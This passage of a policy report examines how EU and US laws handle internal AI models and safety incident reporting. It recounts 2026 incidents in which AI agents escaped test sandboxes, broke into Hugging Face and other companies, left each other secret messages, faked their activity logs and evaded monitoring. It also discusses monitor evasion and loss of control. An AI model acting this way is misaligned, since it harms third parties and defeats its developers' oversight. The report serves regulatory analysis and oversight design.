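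Pistillo, who works at the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that the Act covers internal models through the systems built around them. He relies mainly on Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble. It states that if a provider builds its own model into its own AI system and puts that system into service, "that model should be considered to be placed on the market". A model needs tools and permissions to do useful work inside a company, so its developer will almost always have built it into a system. Kwon and Casper accept this argument. Pistillo adds that, on the opposite reading, the Act would oddly cover in-house systems built on narrow models but exempt those built on the most capable ones.

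Under the same recital, however, the obligations for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes, provided that these are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accordingly treat a model used internally as placed on the market if the internal processes are essential for a product or service, or if they affect the rights of people in the Union. *Are you a GPAI model provider*, a guide by the law firm Weil, concludes from the recital and the guidelines that the Act generally does not apply to models with only internal uses.

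Pistillo's argument also has a legal weakness because it relies on a recital. A recital can help interpret an article, but under the case law he cites it cannot override one, and Article 2 does not mention putting models into service. The exception is also in a recital, so recitals cannot settle the matter for either side. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer. In the meantime, the Commission will enforce the Act according to its own guidelines, so the meaning of "essential" probably matters most.

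A model that maintains the code behind a company's public chatbot is probably essential to a service. One that ranks job applicants, or reads users' posts to decide what to show them, affects people's rights. It is harder to say whether a model that designs and trains the next model is essential, because the product it contributes to does not exist yet. A company that writes most of its code with AI would have trouble arguing that it could manage without AI, but it might argue that any given internal model was replaceable.

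Such a company might also rely on Article 2(6), which exempts models and systems that a company builds and uses only for scientific research and development. Pistillo thinks this exemption is narrow. He borrows a distinction from the EU's chemicals regulation, which treats scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, and product-oriented research as work towards making or improving a product. By analogy, the exemption would cover a small model that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study it, but not an agent that speeds up the development of commercial models. The analogy is reasonable, but no court has adopted it, and AI research has no obvious equivalent of the one-tonne limit.

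If "own use in the Union" means use by staff in Europe, an American company could avoid the Act by keeping an internal model away from its Paris or Dublin office. Pistillo replies that the Act also covers systems abroad whose output is used in the Union, which could include research results that colleagues in Europe use.

The dispute concerns only the unclear case of a model from a new pre-training run that the company keeps for itself or has not yet decided to sell. The Commission treats everything that a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, from the start of that run. The Act therefore covers a helpful-only version of a model already on sale in Europe, and the Model Report must describe the versions in use and how their risks differ. A model that the company is preparing to sell is also subject to risk assessment while only employees use it.

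| What the AI Office receives | Model intended for the EU market | Model kept for internal use |
|---|---|---|
| **Notification** | Within two weeks of the company knowing that training will cross 10²⁵ operations | Only if the Act covers the model |
| **Framework** | A general description of the company's procedures | The same document, if the company has one for other models |
| **Model Report** | By release, including earlier internal use | None, unless internal use counts as placing on the market |
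| **Serious incident reports** | Throughout the model's life | Throughout the model's life, if the Act covers it |
| **Documents and access on request** | Yes | Only if the Act covers the model |

The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the duty to notify as covering models "to be placed on the EU market", so a company that doesn't plan to sell its model could conclude that it need not notify anyone about it. Kwon and Casper expect the AI Office to learn about such a company's general policy and perhaps an eventual accident, but not about the internal model's abilities.

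Andrš advises companies not to assume that a model is outside the EU AI Act because it stays in-house. Being wrong about this has become riskier. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models and require changes, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with $2 billion in revenue could be fined up to $60 million.

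### Regulators have to know what to ask about

The power to demand documents helps only if officials know there is something to demand. Normally a regulator establishes that an activity falls under its law, then requires information, then checks compliance. Kwon and Casper argue that internal models make this process circular. To show that the law applies, officials need to know the model's training compute, abilities and uses, but often they can compel the company to provide that information only after showing that the law applies.

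The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025, would oblige developers to give the Department of Energy code, training data and model weights on request. It would also ban them from deploying a model without complying, but only when the model leaves the developer's custody. A company could therefore run a powerful model internally for years, in breach of its duty to take part. The department would have no reason to send a request unless a whistleblower came forward or the company released the model.

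Regulators of other dangerous technologies do not wait for such a signal. American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies submit trial protocols to the Food and Drug Administration before testing a drug on people.

Large developers in New York and Illinois must file a disclosure statement, which helps officials identify the companies the law covers, although it does not have to name their models. California requires no equivalent filing, so its officials have to work out for themselves which companies are covered.

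For the leading companies, the circle is easier to break than Kwon and Casper suggest. OpenAI and Anthropic are known to have internal models, and an official can request a list of all models above a certain size without knowing their names. The states have no rule requiring such a list, but New York's new office may be able to require one by regulation, without waiting for the legislature. Each entry could give just a code name, the training compute, the date internal use began and the kinds of work the model does. The circle is harder to break for a company that nobody suspects of having a frontier model, and a list would not help there.

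### A list of things to disclose

Charnock and colleagues ask what an outsider would need to know about models used inside a company. They include any model that does "privileged" work for its developer, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can also use it. Leaving out public models would create a loophole, since a public model with extra permissions can be as risky in-house as a secret one. Their questions fall into four groups.

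| Category | Examples of what a company would disclose | What outsiders gain | Main risk | Suggested protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities** | How internal models differ from public ones; scores on coding and AI research tests; share of in-house computing they use | Early sight of jumps in ability | Rivals learn about strategy and speed up | Rounded or delayed figures; details to regulators first |
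| **Usage** | Tasks; how long models work without human direction; share of changes to training code that an expert reviews | A sense of how far an accident could spread | Rivals copy methods; critics attack | General public description; details in confidence |
| **Safety measures** | Monitoring; attempts to defeat it; results of misalignment tests | Experts can find weaknesses | Attackers find them too | Redaction; secure channels |
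| **Governance** | Forbidden uses; who has access; planned response to worrying behaviour | Evidence on insider risk and on preparation | Weak procedures become public | Confidential review |

The company would update its answers every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. If it can answer only a few questions, Charnock and colleagues would start with four: which worrying behaviours it watches for and how it would respond, how its internal models' abilities differ from its public models', what safety measures it has, and what share of the changes to its training code a human expert reviews.

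The share of changes that experts reviewed is an especially useful figure because an outsider could check it. If a company said that experts reviewed 90% of changes, an auditor could draw 100 changes at random from its records and expect to find about 10 without a review. Finding 30 would be strong evidence that the figure was wrong. The auditor would still not know how carefully the experts had read the other 70.

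Surprisingly, the list leaves out how many internal models a company is running and how long each has been in use. Charnock and colleagues considered asking both questions but gave them lower priority. If the regulator's first problem is that it doesn't know which models exist, an inventory should come near the top. It would also take very little work to prepare.

Charnock and colleagues also expect companies to have only weak reasons to mislead, because a written record could embarrass them later. That deterrent works only if the truth eventually comes out. Thousands of users will notice if a public model's documentation is wrong, but evidence contradicting an internal model's record might never surface, so these disclosures need an outside check more than the remark suggests. Charnock and colleagues do acknowledge that an outsider without access would struggle to confirm a report, and they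 call for stronger external oversight.

### Confidentiality and competition

Companies have good reasons to keep some of this information from rivals. Disclosing a sudden shift of computing towards internal work may reveal a new training run months before release. It may also make competitors hurry, which would work against the purpose of a safety rule. Charnock and colleagues answer that companies can publish rounded or delayed figures and give the exact ones to regulators or to outside reviewers under non-disclosure agreements. This deals with most of the problem, although a government office that collects the plans of every leading laboratory would be an attractive target for spies.

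Kwon and Casper take that danger seriously, but observe that banking, nuclear and drug regulators already handle secrets of this kind. They also argue that competition is a reason for outside scrutiny. An internal model may be the most valuable thing a company has, but protecting it properly requires isolated networks, tight access controls, and checks on staff and suppliers, all of which are expensive and slow work down. Competition tempts companies to skimp on these measures, so it makes security worse if nobody outside can see how well they protect their models.

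Details of monitoring are more sensitive, because an attacker or a misaligned model that learned them could look for ways around it. Charnock and colleagues therefore say that companies can usually describe their training methods in public, but should show the specific tools that catch violations only to people they trust.

Disclosure could also discourage testing, since staff who expect to have to report whatever they find may test less. Confidential review reduces the embarrassment, but it can't remove the risk that a regulator will find a company's practices inadequate, as Charnock and colleagues concede. That isn't much of a reason against disclosure, because finding inadequate practices is a large part of a regulator's job. Specifying which tests companies must run would be a better protection, because a company could not then avoid bad results by not testing.

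### Reporting on automated AI research

The state summaries can leave out automated AI research. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint for federal rules from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would require large developers to file confidential quarterly reports on how far they have automated this research and how humans oversee it. Developers would have four business days to report any material change. The group singles out this capability because it could make AI development too fast for any fixed schedule for reviewing safety standards.

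In October the group proposed a framework that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, Defense One). The framework would give the federal government more information about AI's role in that development. At the time, a federal task force under Jay Clayton was shaping the government's relationship with developers.

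The idea has other supporters. *Preparing for Automated AI R&D*, a set of 23 recommendations from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, asks companies to publish information about trends and risks in automated research and asks Congress to legislate on transparency. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* reports early signs that AI is speeding up AI development and accepts that effective governance requires visibility. Companies may be less supportive once someone proposes specific numbers.

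Measurement is the main difficulty. In a June critique of a different federal proposal, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that there is no agreed way to evaluate recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Under that proposal, government scientists would develop the methods later with the companies they would be measuring. The objection applies to any law that sets a threshold for self-improvement, but less to a quarterly reporting requirement. A company can count how much computing power its research agents use, how long they work without human direction and how many of their changes a person approves, even if nobody agrees on what level would be dangerous. The blueprint's emphasis on auditable metrics is consistent with this kind of reporting.

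A single quarter's figures would be hard to interpret. If agents worked unsupervised for an average of 40 minutes, that could be reckless or safe, depending on their permissions. Officials would learn more from figures over several quarters, for example if the average rose from 40 minutes to two days within a year while the share of reviewed changes fell by half. If federal reports used the same definitions, officials could also compare companies, which they can hardly do when each company designs its own summaries.

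The four-day rule depends on what counts as material. If the company decides that, it can treat each small increase in autonomy as routine. Every rule for systems that change continuously has this problem. A numerical trigger, such as the share of changes that humans review falling by half, would leave less room for argument.

### What companies already report voluntarily

Some companies have gone further than any of the laws require. Anthropic has published a risk report on sabotage by its models, and it gave the testing organisation METR internal documents and answered its questions so that METR could review the company's reasoning. OpenAI has described how it monitors its internal coding agents for signs of misalignment. In 2026, METR published the first assessment of internal risk across several companies. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR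 examine their strongest internal models for the assessment.

This is much better evidence than a quarterly summary, because outsiders worked with the models directly. It also weakens the confidentiality objection, since four competitors let the same organisation examine their most valuable unreleased models. If companies can do that voluntarily, a law requiring them to give a regulator or an approved auditor similar access is at least practical.

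Voluntary access is limited because a company can choose the reviewer, negotiate what the reviewer sees and decline to take part next time. Companies with something to hide also have the least reason to volunteer. xAI was not among the four companies. Charnock and colleagues would prefer separate, regular reports on internal use to a chapter in a system card. Companies publish system cards only when they release a model, so a company that used its best model only internally for a year would have no occasion to mention it.

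## Incidents that do not meet the legal definition

The quarterly summaries describe what a company thinks could go wrong with its internal models. SB 53 separately requires a company to report any "critical safety incident", whether or not it has released the model involved, but the Act defines that term narrowly. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. California learned of all these events from voluntary announcements.

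### What counts as a critical safety incident

The text of the Act, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, lists four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or unauthorised changes to them or copying of them, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
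- a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased and does not happen during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

Under California's definition, stolen weights or loss of control count as an incident only if someone is hurt, though one broken arm is enough. Catastrophic harm, on the natural reading, means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Deception by the model is the only category that requires no injury or damage. A foreign intelligence service could therefore copy the weights of the strongest model in California, and the developer would have to tell the state only if someone was hurt.

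Earlier versions of the bill were broader. A California Senate press release for one version gave major cyberattacks and loss of control of a model as examples of incidents companies would have to report. Legislators then narrowed some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm", according to a California Legislature analysis of the amendments. The explainer *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* also says the words "death or bodily injury" came from amendments.

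California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, New York and Illinois give them 72 hours, and the European Code gives them two to 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, developers in California must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, but that authority may be the police rather than the Office of Emergency Services.

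California's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident. The Act doesn't require developers to look for incidents, so a company that never reads its test logs may never have anything to report.

### What OpenAI knew and when it told others

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with their usual safeguards reduced. The models got out of the closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. An internal-only research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, played a smaller part. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The source for the 27 June alert is The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, which summarises OpenAI's longer technical report.

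| Date in 2026 | Inside OpenAI | In public |
|---|---|---|
| **Late May** | A team sees agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet, neither of which OpenAI allowed | – |
| **27 June** | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff let the evaluation continue | – |
| **5 July** | After an outage, the security team opens an incident; cybersecurity tests later resume | – |
| **10–13 July** | Agents break into Hugging Face and spread through its systems | – |
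| **16 July** | OpenAI has not yet connected its tests to the intrusion | Hugging Face announces that an autonomous AI agent has broken into its systems |
| **19–21 July** | A security alert on the 19th leads staff to the connection on the 20th | On the 21st, OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |
| **28 July** | The review continues | OpenAI adds that the unreleased model was internal-only and never meant for release |
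| **26 August** | – | OpenAI publishes its technical report; METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research publish their own |

OpenAI's first public statement came about eight weeks after its staff first saw the behaviour. The leaders who handled the 5 July incident either did not know about the message board that another team had noticed in May or did not understand what it meant. OpenAI concedes that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

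Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) stated that the company had closed off the attacker's access and reported the matter to law enforcement, but did not know which model was behind the attack. For five days the public therefore knew that an AI agent had broken into Hugging Face, but not whose agent it was. SB 53 also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to the state. Hugging Face could have tried to file such a report, but it could not have told officials whether a frontier model was involved.

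OpenAI made its voluntary disclosure in stages. Its first statement described the second model only as an "even more capable pre-release model". In its 28 July update, OpenAI (2026) added that the models had used four accounts on four other online services during the incident, and a few more in other evaluations. Reuters later linked OpenAI to a further incident from May that the company had not disclosed, in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

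### Why the state did not require a report

On 10 August, two committees of the California Assembly held a hearing on AI and cybersecurity. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told them that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" for SB 53, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). He did not say which threshold he meant.

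The incident may have fallen outside the legal definition because of the size threshold. All four kinds of reportable incident involve a frontier model, and OpenAI has described its internal model only as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. If training that model took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, OpenAI would not have had to report anything the model did, however serious.

Even if the model was large enough, the injury requirement rules out two of the categories. OpenAI lost control of its agents and calls the episode a "warning shot" for loss-of-control incidents, but none of the published accounts mentions an injury. If the agents had taken a model's weights, that would not have met the definition either without an injury.

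Catastrophic harm is also easy to rule out, because nothing suggests that the intrusion, though serious, caused more than $1 billion in damage. The agents' conduct does fit the Act's description of catastrophic risk, since they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. The Next Web reports that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Because the Act counts each incident separately, a hundred intrusions that cost $50 million each would not meet the threshold either.

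Deception is much harder to dismiss. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the Act expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion covers only an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception aimed at the developer's controls. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking skill, so if a model deceived OpenAI's own monitoring during the test, the exclusion would not cover it. Nor would the exclusion cover the first unauthorised messages in May, which appeared during training.

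The agents also seem to have used deception, which getting past a barrier does not necessarily involve. According to Mission Local's summary of the METR report, they left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs.

The remaining question is whether this demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI could argue that the agents were only trying to get the answers to a test and came nowhere near killing 50 people. But OpenAI itself has judged that its models are reaching a level of capability "that could allow for real loss of control". On the published evidence, the case for a mandatory report looks at least as strong as the case against it. Snow spoke 16 days before METR and Redwood published their findings, so he may not have known about the logs. The Office later told Mission Local, correctly, that the law was never meant to make AI companies report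 all their cybersecurity incidents, but this doesn't address the point about deception.

The state would have learned fairly little from a mandatory report. The form requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement", and whether the incident involved internal use. The public would not have seen the report. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that the companies' voluntary accounts were probably more helpful than anything the state would get under SB 53. When she asked whether any reports had come in through the state's portal, Snow replied that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, and gave no number.

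The Office's first annual report, due from January 2027, will cover only critical safety incidents. If the Office does not change its view, the report will not include the best-known AI incident of 2026.

### The position in Europe

The Next Web doubts that the EU's reporting duty applies to the main model, because OpenAI never placed it on the market. Whether the duty applies depends on the wider dispute over internal-only models. However, OpenAI says that agents running on another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, copied some of Hugging Face's private evaluation data into a public dataset. If OpenAI sells Sol in Europe, it may have had to report Sol's part in the incident even if the duty does not cover the internal model.

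As a signatory of the Code, OpenAI would then have had five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. KQED reports that a spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, so the AI Office may have heard from OpenAI directly.

### Similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its records of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Staff started on 23 July, had found three incidents by the next day, notified the affected organisations on 27 July and published their findings on 30 July. The incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500.

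A configuration error had left the tests connected to the internet, although Anthropic had told the models they had no access. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's production data. It recognised that the system was real and carried on. An internal research model stopped its attack on another company once it concluded that the target was real.

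The earliest of these intrusions happened in April, so Anthropic had missed it for about three months. The two organisations it had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything either.

None of the three incidents seems to meet California's definition. Anthropic reports no injuries and found no deliberate attempt to escape the test environment, so the argument that the incidents involved deception is weaker than in OpenAI's case. Kyla Guru, who manages policy on cyber threats at Anthropic, told the Assembly hearing that one of the models involved was not a frontier model. She may have meant Opus 4.7, which at least one outside observer guesses was trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. If so, Anthropic would not have had to report the most serious of the three incidents even if someone had died.

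On 5 August, Meta announced that one of its models had hacked another company during a cybersecurity test, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). The Information, a technology news outlet, identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reported that it had altered the victim's internal environment. Irregular, a company that runs such tests for Anthropic and Meta, attributed the incident to the same configuration problem that Anthropic had already disclosed. In a letter to Meta (2026), Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester questioned how the company contains its models and authorises reduced safeguards during tests.

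KQED pointed out that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI and Chinese developers did not mean they had had no such incidents, and Meta disclosed at least one within weeks. Anthropic found its three cases only because OpenAI had published its report, and might otherwise still not have read its logs from April. This is a good argument for sharing such reports with other developers.

### Other American disclosure rules

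Several older laws can require a company to disclose an AI incident, but under all of them the duty depends on who is harmed. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) covers the main ones.

Securities and Exchange Commission rules require public companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. Meta is public, but one break-in at another company would hardly affect its finances. Companies without publicly traded shares have no such duty.

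All 50 states require companies to notify people whose personal information has leaked. In the Hugging Face case, that duty would most naturally have fallen on Hugging Face, because it held the data. It promised to contact any affected customers and partners directly. These notices are about the stolen data, and the victim may not know that an AI model was responsible.

The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misrepresents the safety of its products, for example by concealing a known weakness. That may discourage false statements, but it sets no deadline for reporting what a company has seen. Merken and Scarcella conclude that a company may have no clear duty to disclose alarming behaviour it discovers in testing if there is no data breach, effect on investors, harm to consumers or special rule for its industry. OpenAI was in roughly that position in late May.

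### Reasons for a narrow definition

Developers deliberately test models in situations that invite bad behaviour. A tester may leave a password where the model can find it to see whether the model uses it, or give the model a reason to lie and check whether the monitoring detects the lie. If companies had to report to the state every time a test elicited bad behaviour, they would have an incentive to run fewer or easier tests. John Lindsay of OpenAI told the hearing that the lesson of the Hugging Face incident was "safer testing and stronger defense, not less testing".

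A broad definition could also bring the Office thousands of trivial reports, and it would probably then miss an important one. OpenAI's investigators had to go through billions of agent actions, and models often take small shortcuts, such as finding a test's answers on a public website. If one in a thousand of the runs Anthropic reviewed had contained a minor rule violation, that review alone would have produced 141 reports.

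These are good reasons to exclude deliberate stress tests and minor cheating, but they don't justify requiring an injury. The exclusion for evaluations already covers tests designed to provoke deception. Lawmakers could limit the number of reports by requiring one only when a model enters a real system that belongs to someone else. In the summer of 2026, that rule would have produced one report from OpenAI about Hugging Face, three from Anthropic, one from Meta, and a handful about individual accounts on other services, few enough for the Office to read in a day.

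### Proposals to widen it

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face incident. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. It would have required developers to report each "artificial intelligence safety incident" to the attorney general, according to the California Legislature's text of the bill, and to undergo yearly audits. KQED reports that Wiener still calls SB 53 a strong law but does not consider the work finished.

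OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and did not support SB 53 until after Newsom had signed it. On 21 August 2026, it asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company wants the law to require developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. OpenAI would define these incidents as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also wants stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

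This would be an improvement. The definition does not require an injury, and it would plainly cover what OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Meta's models did. A duty to monitor would also help reveal incidents that would otherwise go undiscovered. OpenAI found afterwards that its current system for monitoring its models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but the company was not using such monitoring on these evaluations.

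The proposal still leaves a gap because it defines incidents by the danger to third parties. From 13 to 19 July the agents also moved through OpenAI's own networks, where they read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator access to part of its cloud infrastructure. An internal model that sabotaged its developer's safety research might never touch another company's data. Of the incidents in this area, outsiders are least likely to notice those confined to a developer's own systems.

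Some of the objections concern OpenAI's motives. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider observed that the company can advertise its unreleased models as frighteningly good at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI found OpenAI's account of its past support for SB 53 "a little funny", but welcomed the request because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers.

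Cost is a weightier objection. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports a warning from Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared sells AI control systems, that spending on monitoring could become a "moat" that protects established companies from smaller rivals. SB 53's duty to report incidents has no revenue test, so a monitoring duty attached to it could reach small companies that train very large models. Legislators could limit the monitoring duty to large developers and still require all developers to report what they find, since writing a report costs little once a company knows what happened.

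Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants the law to require companies to publish records of what their engineers asked for and what the agents did. These records would be very informative, but they could also guide other attackers, so giving the authorities a confidential version seems a better first step.

### Reporting near misses

In the United States, airlines must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of certain events, such as a fire in flight or a failure of the flight controls, even if everyone lands safely. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can also report smaller mistakes voluntarily and in confidence to NASA, which has run the reporting system since 1976 and removes names before sharing reports. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it to NASA within ten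 days, though not for accidents or crimes.

An AI law could likewise list a few events that developers must report even if they do no harm. These could include a model reaching a network it was not allowed to use, entering a third party's system or falsifying its logs, and anyone copying model weights without permission. Developers could report lesser problems voluntarily, with some protection from fines.

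Such a list would have required OpenAI to report its May sighting, and also the 27 June alert if staff had traced it to the same behaviour. How useful those reports would have been depends on the deadline. The table applies three existing deadlines, counting first from the day OpenAI connected its models to Hugging Face and then from the June alert.

| Deadline | Counting from 20 July | Counting from 27 June |
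|---|---|---|
| **72 hours** (New York and Illinois, from 2027) | 23 July | 30 June |
| **5 days** (EU Code, serious cybersecurity breach) | 25 July | 2 July |
| **15 days** (California) | 4 August | 12 July |

OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July, before any of the deadlines in the middle column, so a shorter deadline would have helped little at that stage. In the last column, the shorter deadlines fall at least a week before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but California's falls two days after the break-in began. To require a report before the break-in, a near-miss rule would need a shorter deadline than California's current one.

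Even a prompt report might not have stopped the intrusion, because SB 53 doesn't give the Office the power to halt a test. The report might have helped more inside OpenAI, because whoever wrote it would have had to ask which teams had seen similar behaviour, and might have found the observation from May before the tests resumed in July.

Incident reports would be harder to anonymize than they are in aviation. Thousands of pilots make similar mistakes, but few companies train frontier models, so almost any useful description of an incident would identify the developer. In a shared reporting system, companies would probably have to share reports with each other in confidence or accept that readers will guess who is involved.

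A bill in Congress, which has not become law, would require AI companies to report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill", Merken and Scarcella report.

California does not appear to have changed its definition either. OpenAI made its request in the last days of the legislative session, which ended on 31 August. On 9 September, OpenAI endorsed four California AI bills awaiting Newsom's decision. According to Nair (2026), the bills dealt with independent risk assessments, standards for AI auditors, child safety and biological threats.

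The yearly review that SB 53 requires from the Department of Technology covers only the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. Newsom's office has defended the law as designed to be updated, but legislators would have to revisit the definition of a critical safety incident on their own initiative. New York's new office may be able to act faster, by regulation, once the state's law takes effect in January.

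## Capabilities gained between one report and the next

Companies file incident reports after something has gone wrong. The other reports are due on a set date or when a company releases or changes a model, and a model can become much more capable between one report and the next.

### Who decides when a report is due

The state laws set few deadlines. The yearly framework reviews and the disclosure statements concern the company and its procedures. Only the quarterly summaries cover the risks of models in use, and they are limited to the company's own use. Once a company has released a model and published its transparency report, none of the three laws sets a date by which it must report again on the version its customers use.

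The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), SB 53, requires a new transparency report only for a new model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. It does not define that phrase. Each large developer writes its own test in its framework and then applies it, under a clause that the New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly copied. Developers with too little revenue to need a framework must also report on substantially modified versions, but they don't have to explain their test to anyone.

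Illinois will add outside audits in 2028. The auditors could find that a company had ignored its own test for what counts as a substantial modification, but they couldn't replace a lax test with a stricter one.

Signatories of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) must update a Model Report when they have "reasonable grounds to believe" that events have "materially undermined" their case that the model's risks are acceptable. The Code's examples of such grounds include further training, additional tools, more computing per task, new uses, and near misses involving a similar model. The company still makes the judgement, but it has less discretion than in the United States because its Model Report must already list the foreseeable conditions under which its case would fail, and the AI Office can hold it to that list.

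A signatory must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip an update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (the tools and permissions it has) have not changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model qualifies as similarly safe to a reference model. Any change, even an immaterial one, rules out the first exemption.

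### How a released model improves

Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task on 20% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is 1 − 0.8ᵏ, which is 67% for five attempts and 89% for ten. Repeated attempts help most when success is easy to recognise, as it is when the goal is to break into a system. If the price of an attempt halves, a customer can buy ten for the price of five, which raises the chance of success from 67% to 89% without any change to the model. Charnock and colleagues note that inference compute, the computing a model uses while it works, can raise its effective ability far beyond what its training compute suggests.

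Better agent software, which gives a model tools and lets it check its own work, can improve the model's capabilities just as much. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 20-step task 12% of the time. If new software helps it catch and fix half its mistakes, it gets 95% of the steps right and completes the task 36% of the time.

The developer can also train the model further. Extra reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable, as it did with o1, which OpenAI released as a new model. A developer could instead add such training in small steps to a model already on sale.

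Several copies of a model can divide up a task or check each other's work. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face left each other messages. Kwon and Casper warn that groups of models may behave in ways that no single model does, so a test of one copy could miss that behavior. Users also find new prompts and ways around a model's refusals, and the developer may hear about these late or never.

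| Source of the gain | Who can add it | New transparency report in the states? | Updated Model Report under the Code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **More computing per task** | Developer, customers | Only if the developer considers it a substantial modification | Yes, if material |
| **Tools and agent software** | Developer, customers, other companies | As above; no if others add them | Yes, if material |
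| **Further training by the developer** | Developer | Only if the developer considers it substantial | Yes, if material |
| **Teams of agents** | Developer, customers | Unclear; no if customers set them up | Yes, if the change in use is material |
| **Users' new methods** | Users | No | Only if the company has grounds to think its case has weakened |

Good testing before release can anticipate some of these gains. The Code requires signatories to draw out a model's full ability, using computing, tools and fine-tuning that match the resources of likely misusers and the ways customers will use the model. Companies already do some of this, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which lists flexible token limits in cyber tests and scores over five attempts in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests. The state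 laws have no such requirement. Even thorough testers can use only the software and methods that exist at the time.

### How fast agents are improving

METR measures AI agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. It estimates how long a human expert needs for each of a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to the agents. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it then fits a logistic curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the human time. One way to write the curve is:

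P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's time horizon, h, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If h is 10 hours and β is, for illustration, 1, the agent completes 91% of one-hour tasks and 9% of 100-hour tasks.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimates that this horizon has doubled every 196.5 days since 2019 and every 130.8 days since 2023. The uncertainty range for the second figure extends down to 107 days. A further METR update in November used longer and more open-ended tasks and found some capabilities still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

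If the horizon doubles every d days, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in t days.

| Doubling time | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 6 months | Growth in 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 107 days | 1.8× | 3.3× | 10.7× |
| **130.8 days** | **1.6×** | **2.6×** | **6.9×** |
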